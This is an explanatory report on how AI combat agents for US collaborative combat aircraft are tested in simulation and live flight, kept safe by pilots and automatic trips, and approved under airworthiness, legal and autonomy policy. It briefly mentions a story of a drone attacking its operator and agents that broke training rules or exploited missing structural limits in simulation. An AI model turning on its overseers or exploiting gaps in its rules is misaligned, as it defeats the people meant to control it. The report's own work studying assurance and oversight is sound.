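
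### Agents that are easier to verify

Engineers can also design agents to be easier to verify. In 2022, DARPA announced a programme for this, Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). It aims to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit facts and rules.

In a CCA, for example, a network might estimate from sensor data whether a radar is tracking the aircraft, and written rules might then determine the response. Engineers can read such rules, and established tools can check how they combine. But the rules act on the network's estimate, so a proof that the aircraft always turns away from a tracking radar would provide little assurance if the network failed to detect the tracking.

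DARPA's test case for ANSR was aerial reconnaissance of a crowded city. Teams had to develop software that identifies friendly, hostile and neutral parties and finds safe routes. Success would be relevant to how a CCA builds its picture of the battlefield, but it would be much weaker evidence about a missile engagement, where the aircraft has seconds to respond and the enemy chooses what the aircraft's sensors receive.

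### Who does the testing

These methods all need people who know how to use them. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested, found that the service was badly short of such people. It describes the service's AI testing as largely ad hoc, without a body of AI experts or common policies and infrastructure. One Air Force speaker told the study committee, "We are not classically trained to do this".

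The Air Force traditionally tests in two phases. Developmental testing checks whether a system is safe and meets its specifications, and later operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can carry out missions with it. A chapter of *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 National Academies study, argues that this division fails for AI because engineers have to keep retraining a system as conditions change. Each retrained version raises the same questions again about safety, specifications and use by ordinary crews. The study's committee wanted aircraft that record data in a form engineers can use for retraining, and simulators that can be updated quickly when a new threat is observed.

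Its main organisational recommendation was to appoint a senior champion for AI testing, a general or a civilian of similar rank. The Air Force already had a chief of AI test and operations, the post Tucker Hamilton held when he told the story of the drone that attacked its operator. The committee welcomed the post but thought it lacked the authority to make changes across the service.

The Pentagon has the same shortage. DefenseScoop's *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation* quotes Jon Elliott, an official leading this work, saying "workforce is critical". The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous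 size. He argued that it performed redundant work. The services run many tests themselves, but a service that wants an aircraft quickly has a reason to judge it leniently, so the loss of independent staff matters more than it looks from the numbers.

Testers may also lack access to the system they are testing. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), one of whom is from the Pentagon's test office, argue that many methods from AI research don't suit defence programmes, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. Methods differ considerably in how much access they need. Adaptive stress testing needs only a working copy of the software, and the ACAS X researchers used it without seeing the software's inner workings. Formal verification of a neural network needs the network itself, so the buyer has to secure access to it in the contract.

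If all six companies that can sell mission software for CCAs released an update every month for both current airframes, testers would face 144 combinations of software and aircraft a year. They could automate most of the simulation, but people would still have to judge whether a new missile model is believable and whether a strange manoeuvre is a discovery or the result of a simulator fault.

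## Testing the agent in the air

Flying a strange manoeuvre in a real jet can settle some of these arguments, because the air, the engine and the delays are real rather than estimated by a programmer. It settles less about missiles, because tests of missile evasion have so far used simulated missiles. It also puts an expensive aircraft, often with a crew aboard, under the control of an agent that may do something its engineers have never seen.

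### How testers keep a live flight safe

The first protection is a safety pilot, a human on board who can disconnect the agent and take over. The disconnect must be independent of the agent, so that it works even if the agent's computer freezes or sends nonsense. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that aviation had long kept machine learning away from flight controls, partly for lack of such independent control.

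A pilot can't watch everything at once, so the X-62A also has automatic "safety trips". According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the jet and hands it to the safety pilot. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s, and the Test Pilot School left it unchanged when it began flying agents. Guardrails, by contrast, lets whoever is flying keep some control near a limit.

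Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He also said that all of these flights counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16. That rating describes the whole arrangement rather than the agents alone, which Gray called "completely unproven robots".

Testers also set limits on where the agent may fly. According to Shield AI, the "knock-it-off" criteria for immediately stopping a practice fight on its X-62A flights included going below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

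The altitude floor gives the safety pilot plenty of time. In the earlier example, a jet dives at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second. If the pilot needs three seconds to react and level the wings, the jet loses about 530 metres, and a 5 g pull-up takes another 470. If the floor is 10,000 feet (about 3,050 metres) above the ground, two-thirds of that height is left after the pull-up.

Two jets closing head-on at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cover 1,000 feet in about 0.6 seconds, so a pilot who waits for the agent to enter the separation bubble will react too late. The bubble works only if the agent plans its path to stay outside it and testers have already checked in simulation that it does. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, says it therefore put training rules and safety procedures into the software that connected agents to the X-62A. Agents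 had routinely broken such rules in the AlphaDogfight simulations.

A gradual build-up reduces the danger further. The X-62A's agents flew as defenders before they flew as attackers. This order makes sense because, while the agent is defending, the human attacker sets most of the closing speed and can break off if the agent does something odd. Once the agent attacks, it controls the closing speed.

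All of these protections limit what testers can learn. A flight with a 10,000-foot floor provides no evidence about whether the agent can dive behind a hill to escape a radar. A safety trip also ends the run just as the agent is doing something unusual, so testers may never find out whether it would have recovered by itself.

### Air Combat Evolution on the X-62A

Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. AFRL counts 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between its own Autonomous Air Combat Operations programme and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory developed DARPA's agents. The opponents and weapons were simulated.

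DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first. Its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that using the X-62A let the programme skip this phase and save a year or more. Skipping it was reasonable because the safety pilot and the safety trips offered protection that a small drone would have lacked, and the results applied directly to a full-size fighter.

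Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's account doesn't describe these differences or their size, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the simulations had predicted the flying. One known gap was the lack of rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. Hefron told reporters that agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations without such rules, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Engineers added the rules before the live flights. Some of the agents' earlier success may have come from turns that would have damaged a real F-16.

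Shield AI also required an agent, before it could fly, to win more than 90% of the fights it began in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. Engineers also measured how smoothly it moved the controls, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed. These are sensible conditions for a dogfight, but an agent that meets them can still lose almost one in ten defensive fights.

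In less than a year, the team went from installing agents on the aircraft to flying them against a human. By Kohler's count, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. But the magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfight phase, so the total may be higher.

On the lower count, that is almost 5,000 changed lines per flight. The crews could load new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off. Shield AI says that its engineers refined the agents between sorties instead of waiting for the next formal test event. This is a good way to improve an agent, but it produces little evidence about any one version. If 21 flights with one fixed version had produced no failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 13% per flight. Because the software kept changing, only the few flights made with the final version count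 as evidence of its failure rate.

Repeating a test point also matters because one good run is little evidence that the next will go well. Prince's *The AI Test Force* quotes Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, as saying that people can ask a learned algorithm to do the same thing twice "and potentially get two completely different outcomes." A fixed network usually gives the same output for exactly the same input, but in flight the input never repeats exactly. The wind, the fuel load and the opponent's position all differ slightly, and small differences can change the outcome.

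### The first dogfights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 over Edwards. Some fights began head-on, and others with one aircraft at a disadvantage. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their combined speed. At that closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

Valpiani pointed out that dogfighting had caused dozens of mid-air collisions among crewed F-16s and F/A-18s over the previous few decades. Completing these fights safely was therefore an achievement. The safety pilots never used the disconnect switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said they hadn't needed to take control during the earlier flights either.

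The fact that no human had to step in is limited evidence of safety, because the switch is only one of the ways to stop an agent. Public accounts don't include how often a safety trip ended a run or how many times an agent broke a training rule. Shield AI describes its aim as "near-zero" safety violations, which allows for some. A count of every automatic disconnection would be better evidence of how the agents behaved.

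Outsiders also don't know who won, because the results are classified. Secrecy about tactics is understandable, but the public evidence supports only the claim that agents can manoeuvre close to a crewed fighter without hitting it, within training rules and with a safety system behind them. Gray argued that focusing on the dogfighting misses the point, since the fights were a demanding exercise for learning how to test agents in the air at all. The programme did very well as an exercise of that kind.

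The flights continued in 2024, and in May Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, sat in the front cockpit while an agent fought a human pilot (Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*). His willingness to fly showed as much confidence in the safety pilot and the safety trips as in the agent.

### Tests in other countries

The closest foreign equivalent was in Sweden, where the aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing made three flights with Helsing's agent, Centaur, on a Gripen E fighter between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the jet in mock combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot on board to fire, without live weapons. The pilot could take back control. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

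The Swedish flights went further than the X-62A dogfights because they involved combat beyond visual range, where CCAs will do most of their fighting, and used a current production fighter instead of a one-off research aircraft. But there were only three flights, and both companies have a commercial interest in the results.

France is at an earlier stage. *French Air Force plans loyal wingman flight in 2028* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that the service intends to fly crewed fighters with AI-powered combat drones that year, under a project called Hypairion.

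There is little reliable public information about China's work, so claims that it is well ahead or well behind have little support. In 2021 the Chinese military's newspaper reported that agents had beaten experienced pilots in simulators. In 2023 the South China Morning Post described a paper by Chinese engineers in which a small drone flown by an agent took about 90 seconds to beat another flown by a person on the ground. The agent had an advantage because a remote pilot has a poorer view and a delayed response. Neither report described an agent flying a full-size fighter, and Chinese secrecy makes it hard to tell how much further the work has gone.

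### VENOM and the AIR programme

The X-62A's main weakness as a testbed was that its agents received perfect information. Search noted in 2025 that its tests also lacked contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat. DARPA's successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant to fill most of these gaps using ordinary F-16s.

The Air Force has fitted a handful of F-16s with a kit from the VENOM project (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). According to DARPA (2026), the kit connects an agent to the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software, and the pilot can move between human and AI control with one switch. The kit includes an automatic throttle so that the agent can control thrust as well as the control surfaces (King, in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications,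 simulations*).

The build-up to flight under an agent's control was slower than the X-62A's. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* describes simulations from 2024 onward and months of ground tests on the engines and systems. Test pilots began flying the modified jets in June 2026 to check that they were still safe, and an agent first took control in July. On that flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and took it back to land. By then, DARPA had spent more than $132 million on AIR.

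Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and AIR's programme manager, told Aerospace America that the agents would have to use "exactly the same sensors" as the rest of the fleet, which he called "a sea change". This changes the problem because a fighter's radar points mostly forward, so an agent that turns sharply away from a missile may lose track of the aircraft that fired it. An agent with perfect information never loses track, so it has no reason to learn when a turn is worth that risk.

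Agents on the X-62A had already used a live sensor before VENOM. In April 2026, in a project called HAVE HEAT, they used data from an infrared pod to intercept an airborne target in real time (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). An intercept with one sensor is much simpler than a fight in which several sensors give conflicting data and the target shoots back. The X-62A is due to receive a radar next.

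Weapons in the VENOM flights will still be simulated. The agents will use "flyout models", programs that calculate where a missile would have gone, and human pilots use the same models in training. Any error in those models affects both agents and human pilots, but an agent that trains against them millions of times has far more opportunity to exploit it.

Valpiani set out a sequence like the one human pilots follow in training. The agents start with basic flight operations and move on to dogfights. They then fight one-on-one at growing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it. Next they fight two-on-two and finally four-on-four, which a new pilot may need one to two years to master. At some point the agents will also face simulated missiles and electronic warfare, such as jamming and deception.

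A clean record at one step is weak evidence about the next, because the number of pairs of aircraft that could collide or confuse each other grows faster than the number of aircraft. A one-on-one fight has one such pair, a two-on-two has six and a four-on-four has 28. The agents must also agree on who attacks which target, over links that the opponent may be jamming.

Progress since July has been hard to see from outside. In August, Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reported that the move from single aircraft to groups would happen over the next 12 to 24 months. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Two months is a short time in a flight-test programme, so the lack of visible progress doesn't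 suggest that anything has gone wrong.

DARPA intends to pass its agents to the CCA programme once the flights end, but on Shephard's dates the multi-aircraft tests could run until August 2028. The Air Force wants to choose its primary supplier of CCA mission software by summer 2027, so it may well choose before anyone has seen how agents with real sensors cope in a four-on-four fight under jamming. Valpiani said in July that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

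### Flying the CCAs themselves

A CCA has no safety pilot, so testers have to rely on automatic limits, an operator's radio link and keeping people out of the way. This is a good reason to try agents on crewed testbeds first.

The agents on CCAs have followed their own build-up, which Jensen, a member of the Experimental Operations Unit, compared to teaching a student pilot to hold a position and avoid traffic before teaching tactics (Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*). The same panel pointed out that crews other than the pilot in charge also have to trust a CCA, because in a large strike every crew nearby relies on it to stay in its assigned block of airspace.

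The unit ran its own exercise with the YFQ-44A in early April 2026. Its airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew the drone on several sorties from Edwards, alongside the local test wing. The purpose was to develop procedures for deploying a CCA and keeping it flying in a contested environment, where the Air Force expects to use them, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The exercise mainly tested people, equipment and routines, and provided little evidence about how the agent fights. These tests still matter for assurance because ordinary crews will eventually load the software, enter the limits and send the orders.

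By September both designs had flown alongside crewed fighters, including F-35s in the Fury's case (Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). An F-22 pilot directed a Fury in early October. The Hivemind formation flight took place over the Nevada range on 26 October with two Furies, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*. The flight became public on 9 November.

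Tests with two aircraft can show whether agents keep their spacing and divide tasks, but not what happens when a larger group has to rearrange itself, for example when one of four drones turns for home and two of the others both move into its place. A useful next test would be to cut one aircraft's link mid-manoeuvre without warning the rest.

The Navy has tried a cheaper way to add complexity, by simulating some of the aircraft in a test. On 11 December 2025, Hivemind flew two BQM-177A drones, normally used as targets, over the sea off Point Mugu in California. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, called the demonstration a step towards the Navy's own CCAs. ASDNews (2026) reports that the drones, together with a simulated F-18, defended patrol positions against computer-generated adversaries. Testers call this mixture of real aircraft, simulators with people in them and forces run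 entirely by software "live, virtual and constructive".

This method lets a few real aircraft face dozens of simulated enemies without any risk of hitting them. The drones' motion, fuel use and radio delays are real, but the agent receives clean data about the enemies unless testers deliberately corrupt it. With clean data, the agent again has the perfect information that VENOM is meant to remove.

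### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. No one was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, reviewed the accident with the Air Force and resumed flying on 21 May.

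Both quantities matter most just after take-off, when the aircraft is slow and close to the ground. The wings must produce as much lift as the aircraft weighs, and lift grows with the square of speed. A jet that is 10% heavier than its autopilot calculated therefore needs about 5% more speed to stay up at the same angle to the air. If the autopilot raises the nose at the speed for the lighter weight, the jet may not climb, or the wings may stall.

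The centre of gravity is the point where the aircraft balances. If it is further back than the autopilot has calculated, the tail has less leverage to steady the nose, and a given movement of the controls swings the nose further than expected. The autopilot then overcorrects, perhaps by more each time. General Atomics has not said how large its error was or in which direction, so either mechanism, or both, could have been involved.

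Whatever the details, the fault was in the flight autonomy, the part of the software that people worry about least. No mission package could have saved the aircraft, because its autopilot incorrectly predicted how it would fly.

VENOM leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, so an agent on those jets relies on flight controls that have been flown for decades. On a CCA, the same agent relies on a new autopilot in a new airframe. A good record on the F-16 is therefore some evidence about the agent's tactics, but not about whether the CCA will carry out its commands correctly.

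Separating the two software packages has a similar limit. Autonomy Global's panel described the separation as the key to speed, because engineers can replace mission autonomy without touching safety-critical flight controls. This helps, but the packages still affect each other through the aircraft. When mission autonomy releases a missile from one side, the jet gets lighter and its balance shifts. When it commands a hard turn with full fuel, the autopilot needs the correct weight to calculate whether the jet can make the turn. Testers therefore have to check the packages together at the extremes of loading, including just after a release, and repeat some of those checks whenever either package changes.

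### How much risk to take in testing

The Air Force presented the crash as evidence that its approach works. It said its strategy is to accept risk in buying and testing aircraft instead of in operations. Col. Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge of the portfolio, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the programme was set up to learn "even when the learning comes from 'failing forward'".

The reasoning behind this is sound but incomplete. Lt. Col. Michael Pacini, who commanded a test squadron at Edwards, told Prince that skipping testing would leave combat units with all the risk, while endless testing would mean they never got the aircraft. Losses during testing are easier to accept with an uncrewed jet, because a crash over empty desert wastes money and time but doesn't kill a pilot.

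Suppose, to use invented figures, that a fault destroys an aircraft once in 200 sorties and that each aircraft costs up to $30 million. A fleet of 150, each flying one sortie a day, would lose three aircraft every four days. Commanders would have to ground the fleet during a war or accept the losses. Finding the same fault in testing would mean losing one aircraft and a few weeks.

But testers have to find the fault first, and they would have only a 22% chance of encountering it in 50 flights and a 63% chance in 200. Wolfe (2026), in *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap*, argued that the crash exposed a weakness in "fail fast", the Silicon Valley idea of learning through quick, cheap failures. If a programme has only a few costly prototypes, a crash can slow or stop the repeated trials that the idea depends on, as this one did when it halted YFQ-42A flights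 for six weeks.

Helfrich answered that the programme as a whole never stopped, because Anduril's aircraft kept flying and General Atomics continued its ground tests. Having two suppliers helped because the fault was in one company's autopilot. If both designs carried the same primary mission package and it had a fault, both would have to stop.

A fast schedule also leaves less time to learn from testing. The Air Force awarded production contracts for both designs on 17 June, less than four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight. Testing reduces operational risk only if its findings can still change what the service buys, which is harder once production has begun.

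Losses are easiest to justify when they reveal faults that only flight can expose, such as an unexpected interaction between the air and the controls. A miscalculated weight may not be such a fault, since engineers can weigh an aircraft and can often catch this kind of error by running the real autopilot in a ground simulation. "Failing forward" could describe either an acceptable loss or an avoidable mistake, and it's impossible to say which this crash was without a fuller public account of the accident.

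It also doesn't carry over to flights with people nearby. A CCA that fails beside a crewed fighter can kill the fighter's pilot. Gen. Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist the aircraft unless they were completely satisfied it was safe to fly with. One collision could lose the programme more trust than years of successful tests had built.

### Threats that live tests have left out

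Publicly reported live tests are now quite varied, but each one replaced some important part of combat with software or left it out.

| Test | What was real | What was simulated or absent |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | The fighter | Opponents and weapons |
| X-62A dogfights, from September 2023 | The fighter and a crewed F-16 | Weapons, and the sensors needed to find the opponent |
| Have Remy, 2025 | The fighter | The missile |
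| Navy drones, December 2025 | Two jet drones | The F-18 and every adversary |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | The fighter, an infrared sensor and a target | An attack on the fighter |
| VENOM, July 2026 | An ordinary F-16 | Combat, which comes later in the programme |

None of these tests exposed an agent to an unlisted radar, detected by the aircraft's own warning receiver, while a jammer disrupted its data link and satellite navigation. None included layered missile sites that share information, or a decoy placed by an opponent to draw the agent off course. The invented sortie has these conditions, and they are where the case for letting an agent act alone is strongest.

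Testers could include much of this without firing anything. Military ranges have ground transmitters that imitate the radars of missile systems. A VENOM F-16 with a safety pilot on board could fly towards a transmitter that emits an unfamiliar signal from a position missing from the agent's map, and the missile would be simulated. The test would show whether the real receiver detects the signal in time, what the agent does when the signal is listed as unknown, and how often the agent reacts when there is no threat.

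Testing against a real missile is harder, because nobody should fire one at a crewed F-16 and few would want to fire many at CCAs. The Navy's BQM-177A target drone, which Hivemind has already flown, may offer a way round this. An agent flying the drone could try to evade a live missile over an empty sea range. The drone turns and accelerates differently from a CCA, so its survival rate wouldn't predict a CCA's. But testers could compare the missile's actual path with the path in the simulator, and measure how much warning the agent had.

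## Approving the aircraft for armed use and keeping the approval valid

Sending an armed CCA into combat requires approval as well as good test results. In the United States, several offices must agree, each on a different question.

### Who approves what

Airworthiness engineers decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly in a stated configuration and within stated limits. U.S. Air Force engineers use the criteria in a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which covers areas including structure, engines, flight controls and software. Adding a missile requires them to reassess the aircraft, because the missile changes its weight, balance and airflow, and can destroy the aircraft if it hits it during launch. The Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* describes flights carrying inert missiles to check the CCA's structure and handling before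 any missile was fired.

Weapons safety reviewers consider the harm a missile could cause by accident, for example to the crew loading it or to people on the runway when an aircraft lands with a missile that failed to fire. Both CCA designs have fired the AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile in service since 1991, so most of this work is familiar. The new part is the chain of commands that arms and releases the missile without a pilot in the cockpit.

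Military engineers rate hazards using the MIL-STD-882E standard. On its scale, which Hobbs and Li reproduce, an accident is "catastrophic" if it kills someone or costs at least $10 million. Losing an uncrewed CCA therefore belongs in the same class as the death of a pilot, even though the Air Force calls these aircraft "risk-tolerant". Officials who want to accept more risk to the aircraft than to people have to set separate limits for the two.

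The standard also covers only accidents, not enemy shootdowns, so a CCA that is bad at evading missiles could still pass the airworthiness and weapons safety reviews. Operational testers have to measure its survival rate, and commanders have to decide whether that rate is good enough.

Lawyers review the weapon separately. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a similar review. The lawyers consider whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether forces can direct it at a specific military target, and whether any treaty bans it.

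An AIM-120 missile raises few legal problems when a pilot fires it at a chosen aircraft. If software chooses the target, the legal review depends partly on how often the software chooses wrongly and in what surroundings. The lawyers then need the testers' error rates, and an approval for use over empty ocean may not be valid near a civil air route.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such software is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could do this by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then letting the weapon find targets itself, so a human need not approve every shot.

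The directive mainly distinguishes weapon systems by who selects the target. Under the original 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Most autonomous weapon systems need a senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system before formal development, and officials of the same rank must approve it again before units receive it. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt, as are some defensive systems under human supervision and systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but can't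 waive the legal review.

The table applies these rules to possible uses of a CCA. Pentagon lawyers might classify some of them differently.

| What the CCA does | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Turns away from a missile | Not a use of force | No |
| Jams a missile site's radar | Non-lethal force against equipment | No |
| Fires at one contact that the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
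| Chooses a target and fires unless the pilot vetoes it | Autonomous, with human supervision | Yes, for an attack |
| Shoots down a missile approaching it, with a pilot able to intervene | Autonomous, with human supervision, for defence | Probably not |
| Fires at any enemy aircraft it finds in a marked area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Fires back at a missile site after losing its link | Autonomous | Yes |

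The same aircraft can move between these rows in flight. A CCA that loses an approved contact and picks up a different one has in effect selected a target. Jamming can also remove the human supervision that the defensive exemption depends on. A hurried pilot may order an attack on "anything hostile in the north" without noticing that, unlike "that group of four", this probably doesn't name a specific group.

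The U.S. Air Force has promised more than the directive requires. Its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the release decision stays "exclusively with a human operator". This would keep them in the semi-autonomous category, but that category's exemption from senior review covers only systems without an autonomous mode. A mission package that contained such a mode might therefore need review even if squadrons agreed never to use it.

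Outsiders can't check how the Pentagon has classified the CCA. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The directive may soon change or may already have changed. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the order as part of a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the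 3 September deadline. The January 2023 text is the latest version known for certain to be public.

One aim of the memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the order, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The concern is reasonable for the CCA because officials could keep the sentence about human judgement word for word and still weaken it by cutting the testing that shows whether the software does what the human intended.

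Sources also disagree about definitions. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's article argues for tighter definitions within the existing structure, because people routinely confuse the categories. CSIS's point matters more for networked aircraft. Suppose software on one aircraft detects a contact, software on another labels it hostile, and a pilot relies on that label to approve the shot within two seconds. Formally, the pilot selected the target, but the software did most of the selecting, and a review of the firing aircraft alone would miss this.

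### British rules and the UN talks

Britain is a party to the 1977 protocol, so international law requires it to carry out the legal reviews that the United States requires under its own policy. Since 2022, British policy has also required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 directive makes named senior officers responsible for the use of military AI.

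The United States and Britain would probably treat a CCA firing at a contact its pilot had chosen similarly, but they might differ over a CCA that hunts for targets alone in a marked area. The United States allows such a weapon if the senior reviewers approve it. British policy leaves open whether a commander's earlier choice of area and target type counts as enough human involvement. NATO's agreed principles for military AI, which include reliability and traceability, are too general to settle a case like this.

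Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any member can block a result. Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. A group of government experts had until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference that November. No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force before the conference.

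Binding rules have wide support, but not from the states that matter most here. In November 2025, more than 150 countries backed a resolution on the subject in a General Assembly committee, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. For the next few years, the limits on a CCA will therefore come mainly from national policy and the existing laws of war.

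### Standards written for traceable software

Airworthiness engineers face a more technical difficulty because their software standards assume that people wrote the software line by line. The main civil standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. Developers must also show that their tests exercise the code and, for the most critical software, cover every condition that can affect a decision in the code.

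These methods suit an autopilot. If a requirement limits the aircraft to 5 g, an engineer can find the lines of code that enforce it and test them just below and just above 5 g. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from thousands or millions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "turn away from a tracking radar".

Test coverage is also almost meaningless for a neural network. The program that runs the network may be a few hundred lines of multiplication and addition, and one input runs nearly all of them, so a test team could report almost complete coverage after simulating a single missile.

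Testing alone can't show that a learned agent is reliable enough. Hobbs and Li cite a reliability requirement for civil avionics of about one catastrophic fault in a billion. If the unit is flight hours, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a fault, or more than three years on a cluster that simulates 100,000 flight hours every hour. Civil authorities accept claims of such low fault rates partly because a disciplined development process supports them, and much of that process doesn't apply to a learned agent.

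Newer guidance relies on evidence about data and training instead of tracing code. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, developers must define the conditions in which a network will operate and show that the training data cover them. They must also keep separate data for testing, estimate how well the network will perform on inputs it hasn't seen, and confirm that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained. Inputs outside the defined conditions must be detected. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue, and the first kind is much easier to approve.

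This suits a network that recognises runways in photographs better than one that evades missiles. Hobbs and Li noted in 2023 that the European work had concentrated on learning from existing data, and that reinforcement learning still needed its own criteria. An agent trained by trial and error generates its own data in a simulator, so showing that the data cover real conditions means showing that the simulated missiles, radars and enemy crews are realistic, which is the hardest part. An enemy can also choose to operate outside the conditions the developers defined.

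The F3269 standard from ASTM International, a standards body, describes how to keep an uncrewed aircraft within safe limits when engineers can't fully verify its main software. Hobbs and Li call it the first certification recommendation for this approach, known as run-time assurance. The standard covers only dangers that a monitor can measure.

### An assurance case for a lost link

An assurance case is a written argument that approvers can use to combine proofs, simulations and flights into one decision. It starts with a precise claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and attaches evidence to each. A good case also lists reasons each piece of evidence might be misleading.

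A claim that a CCA will not attack a friendly aircraft after losing its link has to name the software version, the area and the weapons, and define when the link counts as lost. If the rules forbid all firing from that moment, the argument for the claim is fairly short, since a simple interlock can block weapon release. The argument is longer if a commander lets the CCA finish an attack on one contact that the pilot approved before the link failed.

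| Smaller claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft detects the loss of the link within three seconds | Jamming tests on the real flight computer and on a range | An enemy might replay old messages so that the link seems to work |
| An interlock separate from the agent blocks every release except at the approved contact | A formal proof of the interlock's logic, and tests with deliberate faults | The interlock gets the contact's track number from the mission software |
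| **Weakest step:** the contact with that number is still the aircraft the pilot approved | Tracking tests with jamming, hard turns and crossing aircraft | The software may attach the number to another aircraft after a gap in tracking |
| The pilot approved an enemy aircraft | Simulator trials with misleading displays | A hurried pilot may accept a wrong label |
| A missile in flight keeps to its target | Firings at target drones | The missile's own radar may find a nearby friendly aircraft first |

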